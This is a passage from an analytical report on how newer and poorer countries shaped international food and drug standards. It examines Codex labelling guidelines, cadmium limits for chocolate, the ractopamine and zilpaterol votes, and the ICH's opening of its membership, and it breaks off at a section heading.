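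The only online session, in 2021, gives some indication of how travel costs affect attendance. The number of participants rose by about half in most categories, though not among civil society groups. However, the guidelines were also close to completion that year, which would have increased attendance anyway.

Ministries of agriculture, trade and the like supplied 60 per cent of delegates, industry 16 per cent, health ministries 13.5 per cent and civil society less than 1 per cent. Industry also made up most of the observers, who may speak but not vote, although the study gives its share as 63 per cent in the results and 84 per cent in the abstract. Seven industry organisations attended all five sessions, but no civil society organisation did.

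Delegations from middle-income countries, as well as rich ones, included industry representatives. Thailand's delegations included 15 industry organisations, more than any other country's, followed by Mexico's with eight and the United States' with six. Coca-Cola had people in the delegations of six high-income and ten middle-income countries, and Abbott, which makes infant formula, had people in those of five and twelve. A middle-income country's seat may therefore go to a multinational company that already has people in several other delegations.

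One of the two most disputed provisions was whether the guidelines should cover warnings such as "high in sugar". Supporters said shoppers understood them at a glance. Opponents called them alarmist and discriminatory, and wanted labels to show a food's good points as well. Twelve countries supported warnings, while 13 countries and the European Union opposed them. The division did not follow income. Chile, Ecuador, Peru, South Africa and Canada took the public health side, while Costa Rica, Paraguay, Australia and New Zealand took the other. Boatwright and colleagues list Uruguay on both sides.

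The other dispute was over which foods to exempt. The United States, New Zealand and the EU wanted each country to decide for itself about sports foods, or thought existing standards covered them. Canada and Kuwait replied that children consume these products too. South Africa wanted labels on foods for infants and young children as warnings, but breastfeeding campaigners feared companies would use any rating on such foods to advertise them.

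The committee did not fully settle either dispute. It did not say whether front-of-pack labels include warnings, but it added a requirement for scientifically valid consumer research. It exempted infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes, and left other exemptions to each country. The text did not ban the warnings that some governments already required, but it also did not explicitly endorse them, so those governments had no endorsement to cite if a trading partner complained at the WTO. As the consensus account predicts, the text was loose enough for both sides to continue their existing practices.

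Boatwright and colleagues conclude that rich countries, ministries other than health, and corporations had disproportionate influence on the guidelines. Their figures show that these groups were overrepresented at the meetings, but the evidence for disproportionate influence is weaker. This is partly because they classed each participant's interests as commercial or public health according to the arguments it made, so a country that opposed warnings counted as commercial more or less by definition. They also concede that the link between their findings and the final text may appear unclear, since Codex reports often leave out who said what. It is also hard to say which side more low- and middle-income countries would have joined if they had attended.

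### Standards for dates, lulo and spices

Newer or poorer participants have had clearer success getting Codex to write standards for foods they grow. In November 2025 the Commission adopted its first standard for fresh dates, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Codex Commission Adopts New International Food Standards at 48th Session* (2025). Saudi Arabia, the largest date exporter, co-chaired the working group. The standard covers features such as quality categories, size, colour and packaging, and took ten years from the first proposal. That pace fits the complaints about timeliness in Codex's 2024 member survey, reported in Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025). The same session adopted a regional standard for Latin America and the Caribbean on Castilla lulo, an Andean fruit.

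Middle-income countries also run committees. India has hosted the committee on spices and culinary herbs since 2013, and in 2017 the Commission adopted that committee's first standards, for cumin, thyme and pepper. China hosts the committees on food additives and on pesticide residues. The host appoints the chair, and Traill and colleagues heard repeatedly that the quality of the chair decided whether a committee worked. They also found that holding meetings in a developing country brought in its neighbours but reduced attendance from developing countries as a whole. Hosting can therefore increase one country's influence while narrowing participation overall.

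A host country has much less control over limits than over the agenda, because limits start from the scientific panels' advice. Other middle-income countries have led work on limits, as Ecuador did for cadmium in chocolate.

Whether new product standards count as a change of substance depends on what one compares them with. Codex would very probably not have a lulo standard if Andean countries had not asked for one. In the 2002 survey, low- and middle-income countries favoured more standards for particular foods, while rich countries showed little enthusiasm. The range of foods that Codex covers has therefore changed in the direction that new participants preferred.

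But the rich members gave up almost nothing. Few European or American producers grow dates or lulo, and a standard for either fruit does not change any rule they already follow. The labelling guidelines covered products that large companies sell everywhere, and the countries that had asked for the guidelines could not settle the most important question in them. New participants seem to find it easier to add a text to Codex than to change one that existing members care about.

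A new product standard can still be valuable to producers, as the sardine standard was to Peruvian producers. A regional standard is less useful in a trade dispute, and Traill and colleagues thought as early as 2002 that the WTO agreements had made regional standards largely obsolete. A Colombian grower can cite the regional lulo standard to a buyer in Panama, but it would probably have much less influence on a customs officer in Rotterdam.

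## Limits on cadmium in chocolate, 2014 to 2022

A limit on cadmium in chocolate matters far more to rich countries than a standard for dates or lulo. European factories make much of the world's chocolate, and the European Union was already adopting its own limits when Codex started work on the subject in 2014. Ecuador led that work until Codex adopted the last limit in 2022. Four of the five Codex limits are looser than the EU's, so at first sight poorer countries seem to have weakened a safety rule.

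### Cadmium in cocoa

Cadmium is a toxic heavy metal that can cause cancer and builds up in the kidneys. JECFA, the joint FAO/WHO committee of scientists that advises Codex on contaminants, estimates that the amount in the body levels off only after 45 to 60 years of exposure. The committee therefore sets its tolerable intake by the month, at 25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

Volcanic eruptions, forest fires and weathering rock release cadmium into soil, and cocoa trees take it up. Some cocoa in Ecuador, Peru and neighbouring countries grows in volcanic soil rich in cadmium, and its beans contain more of the metal than most West African beans. Cadmium stays in the cocoa solids, so dark chocolate contains more of it than milk chocolate made from the same beans.

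In 2014 the EU adopted limits of 0.1 to 0.8 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram (mg/kg), with the strictest for milk chocolate. Cocoa industry bodies negotiated a delay of nearly five years, until January 2019, according to an application for funds to the STDF, which also paid for pesticide residue trials. The applicants feared that some farmers would abandon cocoa and, at worst, return to growing illicit crops. In ConfectioneryNews' *Ecuador's sustainable cocoa future after cadmium* (2019), Francisco Miranda, president of Ecuador's cocoa export association, called the EU's move a political decision "masked behind a food safety issue".

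### Producers ask for a limit on their own product

Latin American governments began to organise while the EU rule was still a draft. *Presence of Cadmium for Chocolate and Cocoa-Derived Products* (2019), a set of slides from the International Cocoa Organization, lists three steps taken in 2012. In January the Codex committee for Latin America and the Caribbean objected to the EU's plans. In March Colombia asked the Codex committee on contaminants to put cocoa on JECFA's list for assessment. Twenty cocoa-producing countries formed a group in November to collect measurements for the scientists.

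In June 2013, JECFA reported that its estimate of cadmium intake among people who eat a lot of cocoa was probably too high, and that even this estimate was not a concern. If health had been the only issue, the committee on contaminants could have decided not to set a limit. Ecuador asked it to set one anyway, arguing that the lack of a limit could threaten developing countries' exports.

The Commission approved the work in July 2014. Ecuador chaired an electronic working group, with Ghana and Brazil as co-chairs, and 31 members and 7 observer organisations joined. So Latin American countries had supplied data, put the subject on the agenda and taken charge of the first draft before anyone proposed a numerical limit.

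### As low as reasonably achievable

Codex sets limits for contaminants as low as reasonably achievable, meaning the lowest level that producers can meet at a bearable cost while consumers remain adequately protected. Members send measurements to a WHO database, and the working group calculates what share of the samples would fail at each possible limit. Delegates then look for a low limit with an acceptable failure rate. When the committee discussed lead in 2021, delegates generally favoured a rate of no more than 5 per cent, adjusted case by case.

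The limit that looks achievable depends on whose products are in the database. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the database holds 900 chocolate samples from a region with little cadmium, none above 0.2 mg/kg. A limit of 0.2 mg/kg would reject nothing and look achievable. A second region then adds 100 samples, of which 60 exceed 0.2 mg/kg and 20 exceed 0.5 mg/kg. A limit of 0.2 mg/kg would now reject 6 per cent of all samples, which is too many under the 5 per cent guide, while a limit of 0.5 mg/kg would reject 2 per cent. The achievable limit has risen, although the toxicity of cadmium has not changed. Even at 0.5 mg/kg, the second region would lose a fifth of its chocolate, a much higher share than the overall 2 per cent.

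The principle gives countries with contaminated soil a strong reason to measure their products and submit the results. It also means that evidence of higher contamination can justify a looser limit, which is odd for a safety rule.

### Sorting chocolate by cocoa content

The committee failed to agree in 2015 and 2016. According to Wieck and Grant in *Codex in Motion*, the working group led by Ecuador, Ghana and Brazil then divided the products by percentage of cocoa solids. Each category could have its own limit, and the committee could settle the less disputed ones first.

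The committee settled two limits in March 2018. For chocolate with at least 70 per cent cocoa solids, the working group proposed 1.0 mg/kg, some large importers asked for 0.8, and the committee chose 0.9. For chocolate with 50 to 70 per cent, it chose 0.8, although a limit of 0.6 would have affected only about 4.3 per cent of world trade, according to World Food Regulation Review's *International Food Safety Leaders and Experts on Contaminants and Toxins* (2018). The Commission adopted both limits that year.

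Limits were harder to agree on for milk chocolate and other products with less than 30 per cent cocoa solids, because children eat a lot of them. The working group proposed 0.4 mg/kg, while other delegations wanted 0.1 or 0.2. The committee also disagreed about dry mixtures of cocoa and sugar, which children consume regularly, and dropped the proposed limit for them, so each country could set its own.

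### The compromise of 2019

At its 2019 session in Indonesia, the committee agreed on a limit of 0.3 mg/kg for chocolate with less than 30 per cent cocoa solids. The EU and Norway had argued for 0.1 to protect children. The committee's chair called 0.3 a compromise, even though it might lead importers to reject more exports from some Latin American and Caribbean countries. The committee recommended that the Commission adopt the limit at once, skipping the second round of comments.

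A week before the Commission met, its executive committee recommended adopting nearly all the texts before it and raised no concern about cadmium, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Seventy-seventh Session of the Executive Committee* (2019). In the full Commission, however, some African countries objected that a limit of 0.3 mg/kg was not strict enough. Fletcher (2019) reported in *New & Updated Food Code Standards Adopted For Pesticide Residues, Food Additives* that other delegates pointed out that Codex allows 0.4 mg/kg in grains and rice, which people eat in far larger amounts. The Commission gave the limit only interim approval and returned it to the committee.

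In *Contaminant Standards for Cocoa Exports*, Mitchell (2021) blames the EU, which had accepted the compromise in committee and then opposed it at the last stage. Jeffrey Mitchell works as an analyst at BCGlobal, which runs a database of contaminant limits, and strongly criticizes the EU throughout the article. Wieck and Grant mention only the African objections at this stage. Both accounts could be true, since the EU and the African exporters wanted the same thing for different reasons.

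Attendance may help explain why the committee's compromise failed at the Commission. Only 45 member countries attended the committee session, according to FSSAI's *13th Session of the Codex Committee on Contaminants in Foods* (2019), a summary by India's food regulator, while Newsome counts 99 at the Commission. But the objectors won only a delay. The Commission told the committee to recommend 0.3 again unless new information justified a change, and two years later the committee did so.

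### The remaining limits

In May 2021 the committee sent the 0.3 mg/kg limit back to the Commission, with reservations from the EU, Norway and Egypt. It then turned to chocolate with 30 to 50 per cent cocoa solids. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate* (2021) lists what each delegation wanted.

| Limit favoured (mg/kg) | Delegations |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | EU, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway, Switzerland, Egypt |
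| 0.5 | Uganda, Iran |
| 0.6 | African Union, Bolivia, Brazil, El Salvador, Malaysia, Thailand, Uruguay |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | United States |
| 0.7 | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago |

The committee chose 0.7, and the EU, Switzerland, Norway and Egypt recorded reservations. If every delegation in the table counts once, the median position was 0.6, so the limit was looser than a simple majority model predicts. The consensus account fits better. Countries that wanted a strict limit could let a loose one pass because they intended to keep their own.

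The chair asked members not to reopen either decision, and the Commission adopted both limits in November 2021 (USDA, *Report of the United States Delegate to the 44th Session*, 2021).

Agreeing on a limit for cocoa powder took another year. The EU wanted 0.6 mg/kg, the limit in its own law. The United States, Brazil, Chile and Malaysia supported 1.5, while Australia, Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Peru wanted 3.0 or more. The committee asked for more data, and in December 2022 the Commission set the limit at 2.0 mg/kg.

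| Cocoa solids | Codex limit (mg/kg) | Adopted | EU limit (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.3 | 2021 | 0.1 |
| 30% to under 50% | 0.7 | 2021 | 0.3 |
| 50% to under 70% | 0.8 | 2018 | 0.8 |
| 70% and over | 0.9 | 2018 | 0.8 |
| Cocoa powder (100%) | 2.0 | 2022 | 0.6 |

The categories do not match exactly. The EU's limit of 0.1 applies only to milk chocolate, and the limit for other chocolate with less than 50 per cent cocoa solids is 0.3.

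### Cocoa growers on both sides

Developing countries did not negotiate as a bloc. Wieck and Grant attribute the African objections of 2019 to trade concerns. Some African exporters already met the EU's limits and feared that a looser Codex limit would hurt their sales, presumably by letting Latin American competitors back into markets that stricter rules had closed to them.

African countries also disagreed with one another. Ghana helped lead the working group whose drafts the other African countries found too lax. In 2021 Egypt wanted 0.3 for the middle category, Uganda 0.5 and the African Union 0.6, while Kenya was among the countries asking for the loosest limit on cocoa powder. Latin American countries were closer to agreement, but Brazil, Bolivia, El Salvador and Uruguay would have accepted 0.6 where Ecuador and Peru wanted 0.7. Soil probably explains these positions better than income.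 The committee would probably have chosen a looser limit if it had had more Andean members, and a stricter one if it had had more members like Uganda and Egypt.

### How much trade, and how much cadmium

Mitchell estimates that a limit of 0.3 mg/kg for low-cocoa chocolate would shut out 12 per cent of some Latin American cocoa exports, while a limit of 0.1 mg/kg would shut out nearly 40 per cent. Mitchell cites no source for either figure, so both are best treated as rough. The working group's calculations for the middle category also show that a stricter limit would exclude more products, with 7.3 per cent of products in Latin America and the Caribbean failing at 0.7 mg/kg and 20.5 per cent at 0.5 mg/kg.

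In 2021, JECFA compared the adopted and proposed Codex limits with the measurements in the WHO database. Between 2.1 and 10.7 per cent of chocolate samples exceeded the limits, depending on the category, as did 16.3 per cent of cocoa powder samples. For some regions the share could reach 30 per cent. The limits would reduce people's total cadmium intake by only 0.7 per cent on average, and by at most 2.4 per cent in any group of countries with similar diets.

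The reduction is small because most cadmium comes from cereals, vegetables and seafood. Cocoa products supplied between 0.1 and 9.4 per cent of dietary cadmium intake in the studies JECFA reviewed, so even a complete ban on cocoa would have cut average intake by at most about a tenth.

The EU was worried about a group of consumers whose high cadmium exposure does not show up in averages. JECFA modelled Europeans of different ages whose cocoa products all came from one region, and found that cocoa could become their main source of cadmium. Food Safety News' *Cadmium in chocolate limits put forward in Codex meeting* (2021) identifies the group as mainly European children whose cocoa comes only from South America.

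As a rough calculation, JECFA's tolerable intake allows such a child, weighing 20 kilograms, 500 micrograms of cadmium a month. If other foods supply 60 per cent of that, 200 micrograms remain. A 100-gram bar of milk chocolate at exactly 0.3 mg/kg contains 30 micrograms, so the child would reach the tolerable intake with the seventh bar of the month. At 0.1 mg/kg, it would take 20 bars.

Few children eat that much chocolate from the most contaminated beans. JECFA also thinks that exceeding the tolerable intake for limited periods may matter less at younger ages, because the harm comes from cadmium accumulating over decades. But the European Food Safety Authority uses a tolerable intake of 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week, less than half of JECFA's, and the same child exceeds that before eating any chocolate. Mitchell argues that the EU ignored its own risk assessment, but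 this stricter figure gives the EU a better case than Mitchell allows. Much of the dispute was about which intake to accept and whether to protect the average consumer or the most exposed one.

### Did producers weaken a health rule?

There is a good case that broader participation changed the limits. Ecuador asked for them to protect trade, and its working group wrote the drafts. Codex allows three times as much cadmium in milk chocolate as the EU does, and more than three times as much in cocoa powder. In 2018 the committee chose a limit of 0.8 mg/kg for one category, although 0.6 mg/kg would have excluded less than 5 per cent of world trade. That choice is hard to reconcile with setting limits as low as reasonably achievable.

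Alternatively, producers may have supplied evidence that a narrower group would not have had. After the 2019 session, JECFA's secretariat asked for more measurements. The new ones covered more regions than those of 2013 and showed more cadmium in cocoa on average. The limit for the middle category then rose. Proposals in 2018 had clustered around 0.5 mg/kg. In 2021 the working group calculated a range of 0.5 to 0.6 mg/kg by scaling from the limits for darker chocolate, and 0.6 to 0.7 mg/kg from the measurements. The committee chose 0.7 mg/kg. This sequence is consistent with the new data having led to the looser limit, though Ecuador's position as chair probably also helped.

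The drafts also show that producers made concessions. The committee lowered the working group's first proposed limits from 1.0 to 0.9 for the darkest chocolate and from 0.4 to 0.3 for the lightest. The EU has the same limit in the category where 0.8 looks generous.

The second reading seems better supported, but whether the standard was "weakened" also depends on the comparison. The Codex limits are looser than the EU's. Yet many countries had no limit on cadmium in chocolate, and without the Latin American request Codex might not have set one either. Adopting the Codex limits makes those countries' laws stricter, though any that would otherwise have copied the EU's limits end up with less protection.

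### What importers did

Mitchell reported in 2021 that Egypt, Switzerland and Turkey were adopting the EU's levels and that Israel and the Gulf states had proposed to do the same. A Codex limit gives such governments another figure to copy, one backed by WTO law. It probably did not change minds in Egypt or Switzerland, which both recorded reservations in 2021.

The EU kept its cadmium limits for chocolate and cocoa powder unchanged when it replaced its main regulation on contaminants in 2023. The Codex limits may make the EU limits easier to challenge at the WTO, but they do not require the EU to accept any shipment.

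Mitchell says that Peru's cocoa exports to the EU fell by nearly a third, affecting 40,000 families, and attributes the loss to the EU limits. Mitchell also mentions an even larger fall over five years, but the limits had applied for less than three of those years. Buyers may have switched suppliers before the limits took effect, but other causes probably contributed.

Growers who want to sell in Europe still need to get cadmium out of their beans, or find land with less of it. Peru led the drafting of a Codex code of practice on how to do this, with Ecuador and Ghana as co-chairs, and the Codex Commission adopted it in December 2022, according to Food Compliance International's *New food safety standards* (2022). In 2024 the Codex Committee on Contaminants in Foods began a similar code for foods in general. The United States leads that work, and its working group prepared the first draft,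 the committee's *Code of Practice for the Prevention and Reduction of Cadmium Contamination* (2026).

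## The 2012 vote on the growth drug ractopamine in meat

The EU let looser cadmium limits pass, recorded its reservations and kept its own law. It would not do the same for ractopamine, a feed drug that makes pigs and cattle put on more muscle and less fat. From 2008 the draft residue limits were held at Step 8, the last step before adoption, because members could not reach consensus. In July 2012 the Commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67. If one government had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie and the limits would have failed.

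### Six volunteers and a safety factor of 50

JECFA, the scientific committee that assessed cadmium, also advises Codex on veterinary drugs. In 2004 it estimated how much ractopamine people could consume daily for life without appreciable risk. Animal studies gave widely differing results, so it relied on a study of six healthy volunteers, in whom 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect. The committee divided 67 by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result, 1.34, to 1 microgram per kilogram a day. This derivation comes from a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) opinion reprinted on Engormix, a farming website. The safe intake for a 60-kilogram adult is therefore 60 micrograms a day.

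The committee then recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If meat contained residues at these limits, an adult would reach the safe intake by eating 6 kilograms of muscle, 1.5 kilograms of liver or about 670 grams of kidney in a day. The committee estimated that a mixed diet would supply about half the safe intake. The United States, the main advocate of a Codex limit, allowed 30 micrograms in beef muscle and 50 in pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The Codex limit was therefore stricter than the American rule but looser than the EU's ban.

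In 2009 EFSA concluded that it could not base any safe intake on the volunteer study, a preliminary trial, which left nothing from which to calculate limits. But it agreed that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer. JECFA's secretary replied that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation, not the original data. The study's six volunteers are a small basis for a worldwide limit, and scientists can reasonably disagree about whether a safety factor of 50 makes up for that.

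### China and the organs

China objected on different grounds. In 2009 its delegation reported residues above the draft limits in muscle, liver and kidney, and very high levels in lungs, according to The Cattle Site's *The Codex Perspective on Ractopamine*. Chinese consumers regularly eat pig organs, including some for which the draft set no limit. Kenya also asked for research on lungs, hearts and intestines, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (Shih, 2012), an article based on Codex records.

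JECFA asked for the full studies and received four from China, three in December 2009 and one in May 2010, according to FAO. It reviewed them in 2010 and left every limit unchanged. It found that intake would still be below the safe level if other organs, except lung, replaced liver and kidney. It also acknowledged that it lacked data on how much lung and other offal people eat, according to the publisher's summary on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online.

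In 2011 the committee's secretary told the Commission that people generally eat lung in place of muscle, not in addition to it, so the residues did not indicate a health concern. That is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about diets, and the committee had said that data on this were lacking. China's evidence did not change the text that the Commission adopted. It did lead to a review and to further work on a limit for lung, which was still pending when the Commission voted.

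### How the Commission came to vote

In 2010 the chair set up a group of eleven members, including Brazil, China, Ghana, South Africa, Tunisia, the EU and the United States, to look for a compromise, but they found none. The United States asked for a vote on adoption at the 2011 session, but some governments that accepted the limits thought that not every effort to reach consensus had been made. The Commission decided by secret ballot not to hold the vote, with 59 in favour of holding it, 68 against and 9 abstentions.

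A year later the positions were much the same, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). This time Ghana asked for the vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The Commission then decided three questions in turn:

1. Members voted 92 to 41 to hold the ballots in secret.
2. They voted 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption.
3. They voted 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, to adopt the limits.

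The question failed by nine votes in 2011 and passed by four in 2012, although the limits had not changed. Attendance rose from 136 member countries, according to a statement by the American trade office (USTR, 2011), to 144. The extra countries could account for the swing, as could governments that changed their minds. Opponents pointed to lobbying. WholeFoods Magazine's *The Empire Shoves Ractopamine Down Our Throats after Razor-Thin Vote*, a hostile account, says the United States and Canada had been canvassing Codex members since the previous year.

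### What the secret ballot hides

Developing countries spoke on both sides. Ghana, Brazil and the Philippines supported the limits, while China and Kenya opposed them. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012), a note to EU ministers, also lists India and "many African and Asian countries" as opponents. But nobody outside the delegations knows how each country voted.

Shih reports that 27 countries permitted ractopamine residues in meat at the time, so at least 42 of the 69 votes for the limits came from countries that did not. Most of those were probably low- or middle-income countries, whose votes were more than enough to decide the result.

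The votes against are equally hard to trace. In 2011 the EU cast 27 votes, one for each member state present. If it did so again, 40 of the 67 votes against came from other countries. Only eight of those countries joined the EU in recording reservations, so about 32 governments voted no without recording one.

The Commission's membership had also grown, partly while the first trust fund was paying for travel. The result could well have been different without the newcomers, but the ballot doesn't show in which direction. The votes of a newcomer that exports beef to the United States and another whose people eat a lot of offal might have cancelled each other out.

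A secret ballot can protect a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also prevents that country's citizens from finding out how their delegate voted. The great powers' views on secrecy have varied with the occasion. In 1995, the United States asked for a secret ballot on growth hormones, and the European Community's observer complained that secrecy contradicted the Codex Commission's promise of transparency.

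### Hormones in 1995 and zilpaterol in 2022 and 2023

The 1995 session is more informative because members first voted by roll call on whether to postpone the decision, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission printed the names in its report. About twenty developing countries, including Brazil, China, Ghana, Nigeria and Thailand, voted with the United States against postponing. Algeria, India, Iraq and Kenya voted with most of Europe. Five countries abstained, all of them developing (Burkina Faso, Cuba, Senegal, Uganda and Zimbabwe). The motion failed by three votes, and the Commission then adopted the limits for five hormones by secret ballot.

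At the same session, members voted by roll call to postpone a decision on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield. Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom, which had wanted to postpone the hormones decision, now opposed delay. Iran, Lebanon and South Korea switched from opposing delay to supporting it. Developing countries evidently judged each drug separately, so a country's income would have been a poor predictor of its vote.

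| Year | Question | Method | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the limits for five hormones | Roll call | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt those limits | Secret ballot | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the limits for bovine somatotropin | Roll call | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2011 | Proceed to a vote on ractopamine | Secret ballot | 59 | 68 | 9 |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | Secret ballot | 69 | 67 | 7 |
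| 2023 | Move the zilpaterol limits to Step 8 | Show of hands | 86 | 51 | 11 |
| 2023 | Adopt the zilpaterol limits | Show of hands | 88 | 49 | 11 |

Zilpaterol is a cattle drug in the same family as ractopamine. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus anyway. The Codex Commission put zilpaterol on the list for assessment after FAO's lawyer advised that Codex needed predictable procedures.

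Ten years later, 87 members voted to adopt the zilpaterol limits at Step 5, the interim stage. Supporters then tried to move them straight to Step 8. The veterinary drugs committee had not recommended skipping the second round of comments, so the Commission had to agree to an exception for that session, its chair explained in a letter to members (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022). The motion needed two-thirds, or 87 votes, and got 84, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. Ghana, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic sided with the United States, while India, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey sided with the EU and China.

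In 2023 the zilpaterol limits needed only a simple majority and passed easily. The food standards specialist Leprêtre (2024) describes two reasons developing countries gave for supporting them. Some did not permit zilpaterol but wanted an international limit so that they could check imported meat. Others thought their own farmers might use the drug one day. Thailand accepted the scientific assessment but objected that it covered too few of the organs its people eat, much as China had in 2011.

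If the EU cast 27 votes each time, support among the other members that voted for or against rose from 63 per cent for ractopamine in 2012 to 80 per cent for zilpaterol in 2023, probably partly because hardly anyone disputed the science in 2023. American lobbying probably helped too. In its *Letter Supporting the Mission of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, NASDA, which represents state agriculture officials, credits the result to years of building coalitions.

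The number of members taking part in the final ballots rose from 69 in 1995 to 143 in 2012 and 148 in 2023, and each vote went in favor of adoption. The limits adopted for ractopamine and zilpaterol were those JECFA had recommended. Members were choosing between those limits and no standard, so a median position between a ban and the proposed limit could not win. In 2023 the United Kingdom, with China's support, tried to add a footnote restricting trade in zilpaterol-treated meat to countries that had agreed to it. Some members feared the footnote would lead to "second class standards", others saw no need for it because Codex texts are voluntary anyway, and the limits passed without it.

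### What a two-vote win was worth

The EU kept its ban, in place since 1996, on growth promoters and on meat from animals treated with them. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) contains draft conclusions for farm ministers asking the European Commission to ensure that countries using ractopamine kept a separate, ractopamine-free supply chain for exports to Europe. According to 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), other opponents also told the meeting that they would not approve the drug.

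Taiwan, which was under American pressure to admit treated beef, was a partial exception. Its government said it would use the Codex limits "only as a reference" and kept its ban on pork containing the drug, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork*. But in August 2012 it announced that it would allow some residues in imported beef. The government was already inclined to open its market, and it could now cite the Codex limit in support.

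The standard's main value to exporters was legal. In *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) expected the WTO to rule against countries that banned ractopamine, but asked whether judges could give a standard passed by one vote the same weight as one adopted by consensus. They probably could, because WTO judges had said in the sardines case that a Codex standard can count even if it was not adopted by consensus.

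But winning such a case would not necessarily open the market. After the 1995 vote, the United States and Canada took the EU's hormone ban to the WTO and won in 1998, but the EU kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs.

### Does voting defend science or waste authority?

HealthforAnimals' *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012) presents the drug industry's argument that the Commission recognised it could not agree and followed its own rules by voting. Without a vote, a few determined members can block a limit indefinitely, whatever the scientists advise. The limits for bovine somatotropin were still held at Step 8 in 2012, seventeen years after the vote to postpone them. Until a limit is adopted, governments that use Codex limits as their national law have no figure to copy.

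Supporters also described the vote as a defence of science. That claim is fairly strong for zilpaterol, where members accepted the risk assessment almost unanimously and opponents mostly cited other grounds, such as their own laws. It is weaker for ractopamine, because two expert bodies disagreed and a vote could not show which was right. But the EU's ban came thirteen years before EFSA's criticism, so the criticism can't have been the original reason for it.

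Opponents said a standard needs broad acceptance to have any authority. China argued in 2011 that it and the EU produced 70 per cent of the world's pork, and that a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. After the zilpaterol vote, China spoke of "the failure of Codex", according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, warned that a tendency towards majority voting might undermine the universality of food standards. Even the United States, after winning in 2012, said voting should be a rare exception.

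The ractopamine vote has so far been an exception. The 2012 session also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits, and the 2023 session adopted 498 new texts, according to FAO (2023). Of the 2023 texts, Leprêtre describes only zilpaterol's three limits as going to a vote. The damage to Codex's authority seems to have been limited to growth drugs, where the opponents would have kept their bans with or without a standard.

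Consensus does not always protect the least powerful countries, either. In 2022 the Commission set limits for aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, in cereal-based foods for infants and young children. It allowed 15 micrograms per kilogram in food aid and 10 in food sold commercially. JECFA's secretariat considered both levels safe, and the higher one made it easier to buy enough food for aid. More than 50 countries, most of them African, recorded reservations (Leprêtre, 2022), but the Commission adopted the limits without a vote.

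*Codex adopts outbreak guidelines; other standards debated* (Whitworth, 2023) reports that almost 50 members, including the EU, had reservations about the limits for infant cereals. If that count treats the EU as one member, the objectors held more than 70 votes. Members cast roughly 130 votes on zilpaterol at the same session, so the objectors might have defeated the infant cereal limits if one of them had asked for a vote, as Ghana did in 2012.

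## Drug standards before and after the harmonisation council opened its membership

Unlike at Codex, most governments had no vote on international drug standards until 2015, when ICH opened its membership beyond the United States, Europe and Japan, although countries elsewhere had long copied its guidelines. ICH has since admitted regulators from countries including Brazil and Nigeria. Because it changed its rules at a known date, it offers a better before-and-after comparison than Codex, whose membership grew over decades. The most useful guideline to compare covers how well medicines keep in hot, humid places. ICH wrote it before opening its membership, countries outside ICH rejected it, and ICH replaced it after opening.

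### How a club's rules reached everyone else

The founders' three markets made up about 90 per cent of the world market for medicines. All three regulators required companies to prove that a new medicine was safe, effective and well made, but they asked for different tests, so a company selling in all three markets had to repeat some of the work. ICH agreed on one set of tests. It did not approve medicines, and its members have occasionally reached opposite decisions on the same medicine. For example, Europe suspended the diabetes drug Avandia while the United States kept it on sale.

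Berman (2012), in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation*, describes how the council worked before it opened its membership. Regulators and industry associations held equal numbers of seats on the steering committee and in the expert groups that drafted guidelines, and both decided by consensus. An international federation of drug companies ran the secretariat. Canada, Switzerland and WHO attended as observers without a vote. Makers of generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, could send experts to some drafting groups, also without a vote, and patients' organisations had no seat. Defenders of the companies' large role usually argue that companies know the latest technology and that regulators lack the staff to keep up with it alone.

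By 2012 ICH had issued about 50 guidelines, and its members had put all of them into effect. Other countries had no duty to follow, but they had several reasons to:

- WHO brought its own manufacturing rules, on which many poorer countries base theirs, into line with ICH's.
- Countries that wanted to join the EU had to adopt its drug law, which incorporated ICH rules.
- The Global Fund, which pays for medicines against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, bought only products that WHO had checked or that a "stringent" regulator had approved. It defined such regulators by their ties to ICH.
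- Medical journals published only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and registration, according to Berman, required them to follow ICH's rules.

From the 2000s ICH also ran two forums where regulators from Brazil, China, India and Russia, and regional groups from Africa, Asia, the Gulf and the Americas, could discuss its work but had no say in decisions. WHO sent drafts to countries outside ICH for comment, but Berman found no evidence that ICH had taken the interests of developing countries into account.

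### Who gained and who paid

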